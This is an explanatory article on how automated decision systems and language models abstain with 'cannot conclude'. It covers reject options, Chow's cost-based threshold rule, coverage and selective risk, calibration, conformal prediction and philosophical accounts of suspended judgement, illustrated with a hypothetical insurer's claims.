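# "Cannot conclude" as a recorded outcome: how automated decision systems abstain, and how abstentions are logged, costed and compared with wrong answers

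## What it means for a system to return "cannot conclude"

An automated decision system takes in a case, such as a loan application or a photograph, and returns an answer. Most such systems must choose from a fixed list of answers for every case, and the output for a hopeless case looks just like the output for an easy one. Some systems can instead state explicitly that they are unable to decide. Declining to give a substantive answer in this way is an *abstention*. A "cannot conclude" outcome is the recorded result of an abstention, stored as its own value rather than as a blank, a crash or a default answer.

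Researchers use different names for abstention. People who build classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) usually call it a "reject option". El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, preferred "selective classification". Pietraszek (2004), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, added a third class, "?", to plus and minus, and compared it to a human expert who admits to not knowing.

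### One more value in the outcome set

A decision procedure maps cases to outcomes. Let X be the set of possible cases and Y the set of substantive answers. For an insurer's claims software, X contains every claim that could arrive, and Y might be {pay, deny}. An ordinary procedure is a function h: X → Y, which assigns a member of Y to every member of X, so even a claim form with half its pages missing comes out as pay or deny.

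The repair is small. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, define a model that can abstain as a function m: X → Y ∪ {∅}, where ∅ is one extra symbol that stands for rejection. They build m from two parts, a predictor h that produces an answer and a rejector that determines whether the answer goes out:

m(x) = ∅ if the rejector rejects the case, and m(x) = h(x) otherwise.

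The rejector can sit in front of the predictor as a filter, so that the predictor never sees a rejected claim and produces no answer to it. It can also sit behind the predictor and work from its output, usually from some measure of confidence, in which case the system withholds a draft answer. Or a single model can do both jobs, with ∅ as one of its outputs. Only the second arrangement reliably lets someone look up later what the system would have answered.

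If Y is the whole outcome set, every case that is not right is wrong, so 90% right means 10% wrong. Once ∅ is added, accuracy alone no longer determines the error rate, because the other 10% may include abstentions. If every claim has a correct answer in Y, ∅ neither matches nor contradicts that answer, so someone has to choose how much an abstention should count.

Language models often abstain in ordinary prose, with no fixed symbol to count. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how these models handle unanswerable questions, uses a second language model as a judge to detect abstentions. Under the judge's instructions, "I don't know", "I can't say" and replies that point out a flaw in the question all count as abstentions. A reply that answers the question as written, without enough caveats, does not count.

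The phrase "cannot conclude" can also mislead, because a system may return it on a case that it could have decided. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took cases on which language models abstained when the prompt offered an "Unknown" option and ran them again without that option. The models averaged about 66% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The researchers conclude that the abstentions come from a bias and not from an inability to answer.

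That seems too strong for all of them. Suppose that the model can answer some cases and guesses at random between two options on the rest. A score of 66% then means that the models could answer roughly a third of the cases and guessed at the others, where abstaining was reasonable. A third is still a lot, and when the researchers asked the models for the cause, the models labelled 94.6% to 100% of these abstentions as due to the case being objectively unanswerable. A "cannot conclude" outcome is good evidence of what a system returned, but separate evidence is needed to establish why.

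### Where the idea came from

The idea goes back to machines for reading printed characters on documents such as bank checks. In 1957 C. K. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out how such a machine should choose among c characters when the printing is worn and the electronics are noisy. He gave it c + 1 possible decisions, one for each character and one to reject. His second paper, from 1970, describes a reject as the machine withholding its decision and the pattern going to "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection". *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers. (Hendrickx and colleagues date the field from 1970, but the 1957 paper already includes the reject decision.) Logic solvers, which test whether any assignment of values makes a formula true, developed a similar option separately. They return "sat" if such an assignment exists and "unsat"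 if none can. *SMT Solver Outputs*, from the documentation for the solver cvc5, gives two possible reasons for a third result, "unknown": the solver's method may be incomplete for that class of problem, or the solver may have hit a resource limit. SMT-LIB (2026), the standard that these solvers follow, requires "unknown" when a solver cannot settle a formula within the limit. Language models, the most recent case, can produce the words "I don't know" as easily as any others, but they often guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and evaluation reward guessing. *Twin Worlds* (2026) still describes reliable abstention by language models as a challenge.

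### After the abstention

An abstention leaves the case open. If the system sends the case to another decision-maker, the abstention is a *deferral* and the recipient is the *reviewer*. The reviewer is usually a person, though Pietraszek also allows for a second classifier, which may be more reliable and more expensive than the first.

Other follow-ups don't change who makes the decision. Chow's rescan runs the same character through the machine again. *Learning with Rejection* gives additional medical tests as a typical cost of abstaining, which add evidence but don't necessarily change who decides. The paper's other example, a telephone system that routes a caller to a customer representative, is a full deferral.

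*Refusal* differs from abstention, although the two can look identical on the screen. A system refuses when it declines to answer because its operators do not want the answer given, whether or not it has one. A chatbot that will not explain how to pick a lock may have the full method.

### Two systems and a thousand claims

In this hypothetical example, an insurer has 1,000 claims, each with a correct answer. System A answers all of them, getting 900 right and 100 wrong. System B answers 800, getting 770 right and 30 wrong, and returns "cannot conclude" on the other 200.

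| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900 | 770 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 30 |
| "Cannot conclude" | 0 | 200 |
| Coverage | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy over all claims | 90% | 77% |
| Accuracy on answered claims | 90% | 96.25% |
| Selective risk | 10% | 3.75% |

*Coverage* is the share of cases on which the system gives a substantive answer, which for B is 800 out of 1,000. *Selective risk* is the error rate among answered cases, which for B is 30 out of 800. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives the general definitions. Let f be the predictor, and let s(x) be 1 if the system answers case x and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is then P[s(X) = 1], the probability that a case gets an answer. Selective risk is E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | s(X) = 1], the average loss over the answered cases, where Y now stands for the correct answer and the loss ℓ is a number for how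 bad each answer is. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, that average is the error rate.

A scores higher over all claims, 90% to 77%, but B scores higher on answered claims, 96.25% to 90%. B's 770 right answers are divided by all 1,000 claims in the first comparison and by the 800 it answered in the second. The first measure therefore counts B's 200 abstentions as errors, and the second leaves them out. Neither is a very natural way to treat claims that are still waiting in a queue.

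Real systems produce the same reversal. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate over all questions, but when only the questions each model answered are counted, the newer one is more accurate, at about 46% (22 out of 48) compared with about 24% (24 out of 99).

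Selective risk can mislead on its own. A system that answered one easy claim correctly and abstained on the other 999 would have a selective risk of zero, but a coverage of 0.1%. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls coverage and selective risk "antagonistic", because improving one tends to worsen the other. A fair description of a system therefore gives both, and the pair is called an *operating point*. A runs at 100% coverage and 10% selective risk, and B at 80% and 3.75%. But ranking systems on two numbers at once is not straightforward, as Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas point out in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*.

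Suppose that B is A with a rejector added, so that both use the same predictor. Then the 200 claims on which B abstains include 70 that A got wrong and 130 that A got right, so B gives up nearly two right answers for every error it avoids. Chow made the general point in 1970 that rejection also withholds some answers that would have been correct, and that the exchange is seldom one for one.

B's rejector withholds more right answers than wrong ones, 130 against 70, but it still does better than chance. Withholding 200 of A's answers at random would remove about 180 right ones and 20 wrong ones, leaving accuracy on the remaining 800 at about 90%. B's rejector catches 70 errors instead of 20, so accuracy on answered claims rises to 96.25%.

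The value of the rise depends on what happens to the 200. If a reviewer decided every one correctly, which is a generous assumption, the insurer would end up with 970 right decisions and 30 wrong ones. If nobody reviewed them, 200 customers would be left waiting for an answer, including 130 whom A would have answered correctly.

### Confidence and calibration

To decide which answers to withhold, a system needs to estimate how likely each one is to be right. Usually, it assigns each answer a confidence and sets a *confidence threshold*, the probability of being right above which it answers and below which it abstains. Chow's rule derives this threshold from the costs of errors and rejections. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that the performance of rejectors that use the predictor's output depends heavily on the quality of the confidence measure.

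*Calibration*, one part of that quality, is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. When a well-calibrated system gives answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% of them are right. Calibration is different from accuracy and sometimes easier to achieve. In OpenAI's example of a question in Māori, a small model with no Māori can simply return "I don't know", while a model with a little Māori has to determine how far to rely on it.

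Good calibration alone does not make a good rejector. If System A, which is right 90% of the time, gave each of its 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.9, it would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its 100 wrong answers from its 900 right ones. B's rejector also needs confidence scores that tend to be lower on the claims the predictor gets wrong.

Bad calibration can make a sensible threshold unreliable. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Suppose the insurer sets the threshold at 0.9, expecting no more than one wrong answer in ten. On any group of claims where the system states a confidence of 0.9 but the true probability of a correct answer is 0.8, two answers in ten will be wrong. The insurer will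 find the problem only by checking the system's answers against the correct ones.

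## Why a system cannot conclude, and how that differs from an error

System B in the insurance example returned "cannot conclude" on 200 claims, and those claims may have little in common. One may require a letter to the customer, and another may require restarting a server. The insurer has to find out what caused each abstention before it can act usefully on it.

### Six causes

The simplest cause is missing data. Suppose a customer claims for a burst pipe but leaves out the date. The policy began on 1 March, so the insurer should pay only if the pipe burst after that, and nothing else in the file gives the date. *AbstentionBench* calls this "underspecified context", meaning that the question could be answered if the context gave more detail. It puts questions that no further detail would settle in a separate group, "answer unknown". The burst pipe could also belong in that group if, for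 example, the house stood empty all winter and nobody knows when the pipe burst.

Even a complete file can support two conclusions. Suppose a driver claims for hail damage, which the policy covers. The garage's report attributes the dents to hail, the insurer's assessor attributes them to a collision, which the policy does not cover, and both reports are equally credible. *Abstaining machine learning* (Schuster, 2025), a philosophical study of classifiers that can abstain, calls this ambiguity, meaning that the case falls where two classes overlap in the training data. A thousand more such claims would mostly confirm that some are for hail damage and some are for collisions. Schuster therefore links ambiguity to randomness, which extra knowledge does not reduce. But this depends on what the claim form records. If a close-up photograph can be used to distinguish hail damage from collision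 damage, asking for one would separate claims that now look identical.

Suppose a delivery drone falls through a conservatory roof, and none of the insurer's past claims involves a drone. Schuster calls an input this unfamiliar an outlier, a term that covers two situations. The right answer may be missing from the system's list, as when a dog-breed classifier receives a picture of a cat. Or the right answer may be on the list but the system has little basis for choosing it, as when a classifier trained on summer photographs receives a picture of a dog in the snow. The drone claim is the second kind, because the insurer must still either pay or deny. A system can spot an outlier by its distance from past claims, without knowing how those claims turned out. To spot ambiguity, it usually needs the outcomes as well. A filter in front of the predictor can therefore catch the drone claim but will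 probably miss the hail claim.

A question can also rest on a false premise. For example, a claims handler might ask the company's chatbot why the company denied a claim that it actually paid. Any reason the chatbot gives will be wrong. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes that a model which answers such a question is really answering a different one, perhaps why an insurer might deny a claim like that. If so, a confidence score can easily miss the problem, because the model may be right about the substituted question. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, register internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain explicitly when it can't.

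A system can fail to conclude because it runs out of time or memory. A fraud check, for example, may have 30 seconds to compare a new claim with millions of old ones. SMT-LIB requires logic solvers to return "unknown" in this case, but other designers classify it differently, sometimes from one task to the next. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded each attempt at a task as a success, a fallback (a safe alternative, such as abstaining) or an error. Running out of steps in their maze task was an error, but running out of turns in their version of Minesweeper, a game of uncovering squares without hitting hidden mines, was a fallback. They differ because the agent in the maze could easily have walked to a safe square, whereas in Minesweeper avoiding the mines is already safe. Even so, an error count depends partly on how the designers classify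 time-outs.

The last cause is a technical fault, such as when the server that holds the policy documents goes down and the software cannot read the policy. The claim may be very easy to decide. If the software catches the fault and returns "cannot conclude", that outcome is not evidence about the claim, and a reason code in the log can distinguish it from outcomes caused by difficult claims. If the fault also brings down the claims software, there may be no outcome.

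### Errors, refusals, blanks, hedges and negative findings

Unlike an abstention, a wrong answer asserts something false about the case. In Arora and colleagues' results on AIME, a set of hard competition mathematics problems, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. Successes, fallbacks and errors add up to 100%, so fallbacks must have risen by about 73 points. A scorer who marked "I don't know" as wrong would see only the 3.1-point loss. For the handler's question about a denial that never happened, declining to give a reason is correct.

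A scorer can also count refusals as abstentions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) instructs a classifier that detects abstention to accept "I'm sorry but I cannot assist you with that" as an appropriate abstention when a question has a false premise. Under that rule, a chatbot that declined to discuss any customer's claim on privacy grounds would get the same credit as one that noticed the company had paid.

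A blank or unreadable output does not even establish that the system considered the case. Arora and colleagues had to score such outputs for a rival method, in which a model gives an answer along with a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = k − (k − q)²

where k is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The worst readable output is a wrong answer with q = 1, which earns −1. Malformed output earned −1.1, so the training treated garbled text as slightly worse than a completely confident mistake. That makes sense for teaching a model to follow a format. It would be a strange price list for an insurer, which would usually prefer a blank to a wrong payment.

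A hedge such as "probably yes" picks a side, so it can turn out right or wrong. Ferrari and Incurvati (2022), in *The Varieties of Agnosticism*, define a complete answer as one that purports to resolve the question. If someone asks who went to the cinema, "Alice and Bob" is complete, but "Alice or Bob" and "I don't know" are not. By that standard, "either hail or a collision" narrows down the cause but leaves the driver's claim open. "Probably hail" is less clear, and the best test may be what happens next. It was an answer if the software pays the claim on that basis, and an abstention if the claim goes into a queue for a person to decide. The 2026 classifier instructions count expressions of "high uncertainty" as abstention, so they could class a correct but hesitant answer as no answer.

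"No record exists" is a negative answer, not a failure to reach one. Suppose the insurer needs to know whether a customer has claimed before. A search that covers every past claim and finds nothing supports the answer "no". A search that could not reach the archive might also display "0 results", but it supports no answer. If the archive goes back only to 2015, an empty result supports "no claims since 2015", which may or may not be enough to decide the new claim.

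### "Not enough information" as an answer

In scientific claim checking, it is harder to tell an abstention from an answer. The software compares a claim, for example that a drug lowers blood pressure in people over 60, with sentences from research papers, and chooses between "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information". If the sentences never mention anyone over 60, "not enough information" is the correct label. A system that returns it has answered the question, which was about the evidence, even though the drug may well work in that age group.

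*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) treats this label and abstention as separate steps. A language model splits the claim into conditions and marks at least one of them as critical. A second model then scores how strongly the evidence supports each condition and how strongly it contradicts it, both from 0 to 1. If the evidence contradicts any critical condition strongly enough, the label is "refutes". If it supports every critical condition, the label is "supports". Otherwise, the label is "not enough information".

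Only then does the system determine whether to release the label. Its confidence is the largest gap between support and contradiction on any critical condition:

confidence = max |s − c|

If this falls below a threshold, the system abstains, whichever of the three labels it had chosen. Unlike an abstention, a released "not enough information" label counts towards coverage and can be wrong. The paper's abstract obscures this distinction by listing the possible decisions as support, refute or abstain.

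The system withholds the label "not enough information" when the evidence is emptiest, because the score measures how one-sided the evidence is, not how likely the label is to be right. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the drug claim has two critical conditions. The evidence strongly supports the condition that the drug lowers blood pressure, with s = 0.95 and c = 0.02, but does not address age, with s = 0.03 and c = 0.02. The label is "not enough information", and the system releases it because the largest gap is 0.93. If the sentences about blood pressure are also removed, the label is more obviously right, but the largest gap drops to about 0.01 and the system abstains.

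The paper's results suggest that the score has problems in practice too. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with the labels "yes", "no" and "maybe", all six language models had a higher error rate when the system answered 80% of the questions than when it answered all of them. For FLAN-T5, the most accurate of the six, the rate rose from 44% to 46.3%. Error rates fell once the system abstained more often, but the first fifth of the labels it withheld were more accurate than average.

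Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that the gap is close to zero both when evidence is missing and when it conflicts. Someone who keeps the withheld label can sometimes work out which happened, because their rules give contradiction priority. Strong evidence on both sides therefore produces "refutes", while missing evidence produces "not enough information".

Whether "not enough information" is an answer therefore depends on the question. It leaves the claim open if the insurer is asking whether to pay or deny it, but it answers the question if the insurer is asking whether the file proves that hail caused the dents. Some clinical tests have two indeterminate results.

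### Does a machine that abstains suspend judgement?

Philosophers call the human counterpart of abstention suspending judgement, which means considering a question and staying neutral on it. Schuster argues that whether abstaining classifiers do the same depends on how they work.

1. Suspending judgement is a response to the question itself, just as believing or disbelieving an answer is.
2. In an "attached" system, one with a separate rejector, abstaining is a response to a second question, usually whether the predictor's answer is certain enough.
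3. In a "merged" system, where a single model does both jobs, abstaining is a response to the original question.

Schuster concludes that merged systems can suspend judgement, unlike attached ones. System B is attached if it is System A plus a confidence threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and B's predictor returns "pay" for the hail claim with a confidence of 0.62. In Schuster's view, B has already answered the question and is only withholding the answer.

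A merged system can learn to abstain in two ways. People can label some training examples "abstention", or the training can assign a small loss for abstaining, say 0.2, compared with 1 for a wrong answer, so that the system learns when abstaining is worth it. Schuster finds the unlabelled method closer to ordinary suspended judgement, since a label learned like any other is arguably just one more answer. The same doubt applies to the "not enough information" label. Schuster's account covers only classifiers, but Arora and colleagues trained language models in much the same way, without labelling which problems were too hard. They gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and something in between for a fallback.

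Merged systems may also explain their abstentions better. In an experiment Schuster describes, researchers scrambled the labels on 10% of a classifier's training images and added a smudge to each one. The classifier learned to abstain on smudged images, and a heat map highlighted the smudge as the part that mattered. An attached system can usually report only that its confidence was too low, which gives an insurer little help in deciding what to ask the customer.

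The second premise looks like the weakest. A person who leans slightly towards paying and says "I can't tell" has not answered the question, so it is unclear why B's 0.62 should count as an answer. Friedman (2013) accepts in *Suspended Judgment* that someone who suspends judgement may favour one side. Schuster also notes that, with a loss of this kind, a merged system does best to abstain whenever the probability of its most likely answer falls below a fixed threshold. An ideal merged system and an attached one with the same probabilities and threshold would then return the same outcome on every claim, though the difference between them may matter to a theory of mind.

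B fits other accounts poorly as well. Friedman argues that suspending judgement takes more than lacking a belief. Cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgement about it, because they lacked an attitude that represents indecision. Raleigh, in *Suspending is Believing*, holds that suspending judgement requires a belief that one cannot yet tell. On this view, a simple creature that forms a belief when its evidence is strong and otherwise does nothing is not agnostic. B is very like this creature, except that B also outputs "cannot conclude". It does so by comparing 0.62 with 0.9, which seems too little to count as a belief about its own evidence.

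Some of Arora and colleagues' models wrote that they were not confident of solving a problem before they abstained. This looks closer to what Raleigh requires, but the reasons language models give for abstaining can be unreliable, as the experiment that removed the "Unknown" option showed.

A person can also suspend judgement while being highly confident. Raleigh points out that someone with a lottery ticket can be almost certain it will lose and still reasonably suspend judgement on whether it is the winner. A threshold system with the same probabilities would answer "no".

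Guilielmo's *Suspended Judgement Rebooted* requires less. A person suspends judgement if they finish examining the question and, as a result, cannot judge either way without being arbitrary. They need no belief about themselves. B could meet this standard on the hail claim if a draft answer at 0.62 does not count as a judgement. So a system that falls below a threshold may suspend judgement in Guilielmo's sense, but probably not in Friedman's or Raleigh's, and not in Schuster's.

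Time-outs and crashes are harder to count as suspended judgement. Friedman argues that someone who starts thinking about a question and drops it when the plumber calls has not suspended judgement. Guilielmo disagrees with Friedman about a good deal but agrees here, because the examination never finished. Raleigh leaves some room for counting a person who has seen only part of the evidence and believes that they cannot tell yet, but a fraud check that stops after 30 seconds does not obviously have such a belief. "Cannot conclude" is therefore a broader category than suspended judgement, and a system that returns it has not necessarily weighed the evidence.

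### What would resolve each cause

The remedy depends on the cause, so it doesn't help to allow more time when a date is missing or to add data when a server is down. The table lists a likely remedy for each cause and one that probably won't work.

| Cause | Example | What would resolve it | What is unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Burst pipe with no date | More data: ask the customer or the plumber for the date | Running the same file again |
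| Evidence that supports two answers equally | Two credible reports on the dents | A new kind of evidence, such as a close-up photograph, or a rule for ties | More past claims of the same kind |
| Unfamiliar input | Drone through a conservatory roof | A person's decision now, and training examples or a rule for later claims | More examples of ordinary roof damage |
| False premise | "Why did we deny this claim?" when the company paid | A corrected question | More time or computing power |
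| Time or memory runs out | Fraud check stops after 30 seconds | More time or memory, or a faster method | Asking the customer for more documents |
| Technical fault | Policy server is down | A repair, then a second run | Changing the confidence threshold |

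## The rule that decides when to abstain

System B abstained on the hail claim because its confidence of 0.62 was below its threshold of 0.9. That threshold was an assumption, but an insurer can derive one from the cost of a wrong answer, w, and the cost of an abstention, d.

### Chow's rule

Chow set out the general rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose the system's best answer to a claim has probability p of being right, and a right answer carries no penalty.

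1. An answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering costs (1 − p)w on average.
2. Abstaining costs d, whatever the right answer is.
3. Answering is therefore cheaper when (1 − p)w < d.
4. Dividing by w and rearranging gives p > 1 − d/w.

If a wrong answer costs the insurer 10 and an abstention costs 1, the confidence threshold for answering is 1 − 1/10, or 90%. Answering a claim at 95% confidence has an expected cost of 0.5, which is less than the cost of abstaining. Answering the hail claim at 62% has an expected cost of 3.8, so the system should abstain.

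Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of 1,000 and 100 give the same threshold. If abstaining becomes more expensive, the threshold falls. With two possible answers, the better one always has a probability of at least 50%, so abstaining saves nothing once it costs half as much as an error. (The cost d has to cover everything that follows from the abstention, including any mistakes the reviewer makes.)

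The cost of abstaining can also differ from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as c(x) and sets the cost of an error to 1, which makes the threshold 1 − c(x). If an insurer has to send a surveyor to inspect a roof but can settle a lost suitcase claim with a phone call, the roof claim gets the lower threshold, assuming errors on the two cost the same.

The system doesn't need to know p exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether p is above 0.88 or above 0.96. A method can therefore follow Chow's rule by learning which side of the threshold a case falls on, without estimating p.

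A system with a 90% threshold should have an error rate below 10%, because 10% is the highest chance of error it accepts on any single claim and most of the claims it answers are less risky. Chow showed that the overall error rate can be calculated from how the abstention rate changes with the threshold. Suppose raising the threshold from 90% to 91% makes the system abstain on 20 more claims. Each had a 9% to 10% chance of a wrong answer, so the change avoids about two errors and gives up about 18 right answers. Adding up such steps gives the error rate without anyone checking an answer, provided the probabilities are correct.

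### A threshold for each answer

Wrong answers rarely all cost the same. Suppose that paying a claim that the insurer should have denied costs 10, denying a claim that it should have paid costs 20, and abstaining still costs 1. Let q be the probability that the claim should be paid. Paying then costs 10(1 − q) on average, and denying costs 20q. The system should

- pay when 10(1 − q) < 1, so when q is above 0.9
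- deny when 20q < 1, so when q is below 0.05
- abstain in between.

The system pays a claim that has a 92% chance of deserving payment, but sends a claim with the same chance of deserving denial to a person. If the cost of abstaining rose to about 6.7, the two thresholds would meet at one third, and the system would pay whenever q was above that value and deny otherwise.

Separate thresholds can make sense even when all errors cost the same. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* proposes one per class to compensate for errors in the estimated probabilities. If a system's probability estimates tend to be too high for denials but not for payments, for example, a higher threshold for denials corrects for that.

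*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that error costs are usually unknown in practical applications. An insurer that doesn't know its costs can instead set a limit that is easier to state, such as the number of claims its staff can review or the error rate it will tolerate on the claims the system decides.

### Beating the best classifier that always answers

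Some claims are uncertain however good the software is. The Bayes error rate is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach if it had to answer every case. Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024), in *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*, proved that by abstaining, a system can get below this rate on the cases it answers.

A system that abstains can have a lower error rate on the claims it answers than the best possible classifier that always answers. Suppose the best possible answer is right 99% of the time on half of all claims and 70% of the time on the other half. The best classifier that always answers is then wrong on 15.5% of claims. A system that abstains on the harder half is wrong on 1% of the claims it answers, though it is no better at predicting the hard ones.

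The proof shows that, for a given share of abstentions, the error rate is lowest when the system abstains on the cases where the most likely answer has the lowest probability. As that share grows, the lowest achievable error rate falls or stays level, without jumps. So every achievable error rate has a smallest share of abstentions that achieves it.

That share can be very small or very large. Suppose an insurer gives each claim a fraud score, half of the claims are fraudulent, and the scores of honest and fraudulent claims follow two bell curves of equal width. The formulas of Ndaoud and colleagues give the share of claims the system must leave undecided to be wrong on only 1% of the rest.

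| Distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations | Lowest error rate without abstaining | Share left undecided for a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3% | 4% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 28% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 81% |
| 1 | 30.9% | over 99.99% |

Abstention is well worth using in the top row and useless in the bottom one. The change from one to the other becomes abrupt as the target error rate approaches zero. The share of cases on which the classifier must abstain then tends to zero if the distance is more than half of what an always-answering classifier would need, and to 100% if it is less.

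The result assumes the system knows the true probability of each answer. Reaching any target, however strict, also requires some cases to be almost certain. In the example with 99% and 70%, no amount of abstaining would bring the error rate down to 0.5%.

Real data does not reliably satisfy either assumption. Ndaoud and colleagues tested their method by predicting which of 6,172 US defendants would reoffend. They set a 5% target for each of the two types of error and used a quarter of the records to choose the thresholds. The error rates on new defendants averaged 9.6% and 12.1%, even though the system left about 98% of cases undecided. Two per cent of the records used to choose the thresholds is about 31 people, too few to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 10% one. The method also picks the threshold that performs well on those same records, and Ndaoud and colleagues describe it as a heuristic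 with no guarantee for finite samples.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by proposing thresholds on one half of the calibration data and testing them on the other. A threshold passes only if the upper confidence limit on its error rate is below the target. This is safer, but a strict target may be impossible to certify. With 60 to 350 answered cases, certifying a 5% target requires an observed error rate below about 2% to 3%. In five of six runs, the full system certified no threshold at that target, so it abstained on every case.

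### Conformal prediction: two labels or none

Conformal prediction is a method that returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. In a common version, the insurer takes past claims with known outcomes and scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. It then finds a cut-off that about 90% of these scores do not exceed. For a new claim, the system scores "pay" and "deny" in the same way and keeps every answer that does not exceed the cut-off. The set will contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time on average, provided that new claims resemble the old ones. (The formal condition is exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the claims is equally probable.)

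With two possible answers, a set can hold one label, both or neither. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that answers only when the set holds exactly one label. The paper interprets two labels as ambiguity, because both answers look plausible, and an empty set as novelty, because neither does. The hail claim should produce a set with both labels, and the drone in the conservatory should produce an empty set.

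That interpretation depends on the score. Under the version above, a cut-off of 0.6 admits any answer with a probability of at least 0.4, so a claim whose two answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 gets both labels. A cut-off of 0.3 admits only answers with a probability of at least 0.7, so the same claim gets none. With this score and two possible answers, a system with a fixed cut-off can produce two-label sets or empty sets, but not both. An empty set then means that the model's highest probability is lower than usual, which is little evidence that the claim is unfamiliar. If the model gave one answer about the drone a probability of 0.97, the set would hold only that label and the system would answer.

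The 90% guarantee also covers all the sets, not just the answered cases. A two-label set always contains the right answer, so it never counts as an error, while an empty set always does. Suppose that exactly 100 of 1,000 sets miss the right answer, 400 sets hold both labels and none are empty. All 100 errors then fall among the 600 answered claims, which makes the selective risk 16.7%. In general it is

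selective risk = (ε − e) / s

where ε is the share of all sets that miss, e is the share that are empty and s is the share with one label. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used several different formulas for this rate, and that even the closest was only approximately right, and only with a large calibration set.

A high average across all cases can hide much worse results on a rare class. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested conformal prediction on 15 datasets, with a target that 90% of the sets of possible answers it produced should contain the right one. With the standard method, only 30.5% of sets for rare-class cases did so on average. On a dataset of lorry parts in which 1.7% had failed, the figure was below 1% for some models. A method can miss every failed part in that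 dataset and still be right about more than 98% of all parts. Calculating a separate cut-off for each class raised the rare-class average to 92.2%, but also raised the abstention rate from 12.5% to 38.3%.

### "To be decided" as a learned class

A system can also learn from examples when to abstain. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a text classifier to return YES, NO or TBD ("to be decided"). Most of the training data came from pairs of sentences. The label was YES if the first sentence supported the second, NO if it contradicted it, and TBD if it did neither. For example, a manager's approval of one new project does not establish that the manager approved all of them.

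A model with TBD as a third answer alongside YES and NO can assign a high probability to a case being undecidable, whereas a threshold on a yes-or-no model only shows that neither answer is likely enough. An operator can still add thresholds to the three-answer model, so that a weak YES becomes TBD. Both kinds of case then produce the same output, and only the stored probabilities can distinguish a case that looks undecidable from one where the model split most of the probability between YES and NO.

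The correct answer was TBD for 14,064 of the 44,597 test pairs, and the model returned TBD almost exactly as often, 14,070 times. An insurer that checked only the overall abstention rate would have missed that the model answered YES or NO to 2,872 of the true TBD cases, about a fifth, and returned TBD on 2,878 cases that had a definite answer.

The evidence that learning the TBD class works better than using a threshold is weak. Chandrasekaran compares the three-class model with a version forced to choose YES or NO, which necessarily gets every TBD case wrong. The tests apply thresholds only to the three-class model and omit the natural comparison, an ordinary yes-or-no classifier with a threshold. The test data is also mostly sentence pairs, so a company would have to retest the model on its own decisions.

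### Asking a language model more than once

A language model that writes free text may not give a usable probability, but its answers can vary between attempts. Suppose the insurer asks a model ten times whether a policy covers a burst pipe in an empty house. A program groups replies that mean the same thing and counts them. The system answers yes if nine replies are yes, but abstains if six are yes and four are no.

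The share of replies that agree replaces p in Chow's rule, but 90% agreement may not mean a 90% chance of being right, because a model that has learned something false may repeat it ten times. Sampling several replies also multiplies the computation required. Kalai and colleagues have also tested a consistency check.

Saeed and colleagues tried a check that needs less computation, using a model that chooses from a numbered list. They moved the options to different positions and compared the two results, since a model that can answer the question should choose the same option wherever it appears. This doubled the computation, so they used the check only on their smaller model, where it helped only slightly. In 27 tests with a 10% error target, the system's error rate exceeded the target four times with the check and five times without it.

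### Calibration and confident errors

According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, the exact probabilities that Chow's rule needs are not available in practice. If a model is systematically overconfident, recalibration can lower its stated confidence to match how often it has been right. The insurer can then choose a threshold knowing roughly how often the model is right at that level of confidence.

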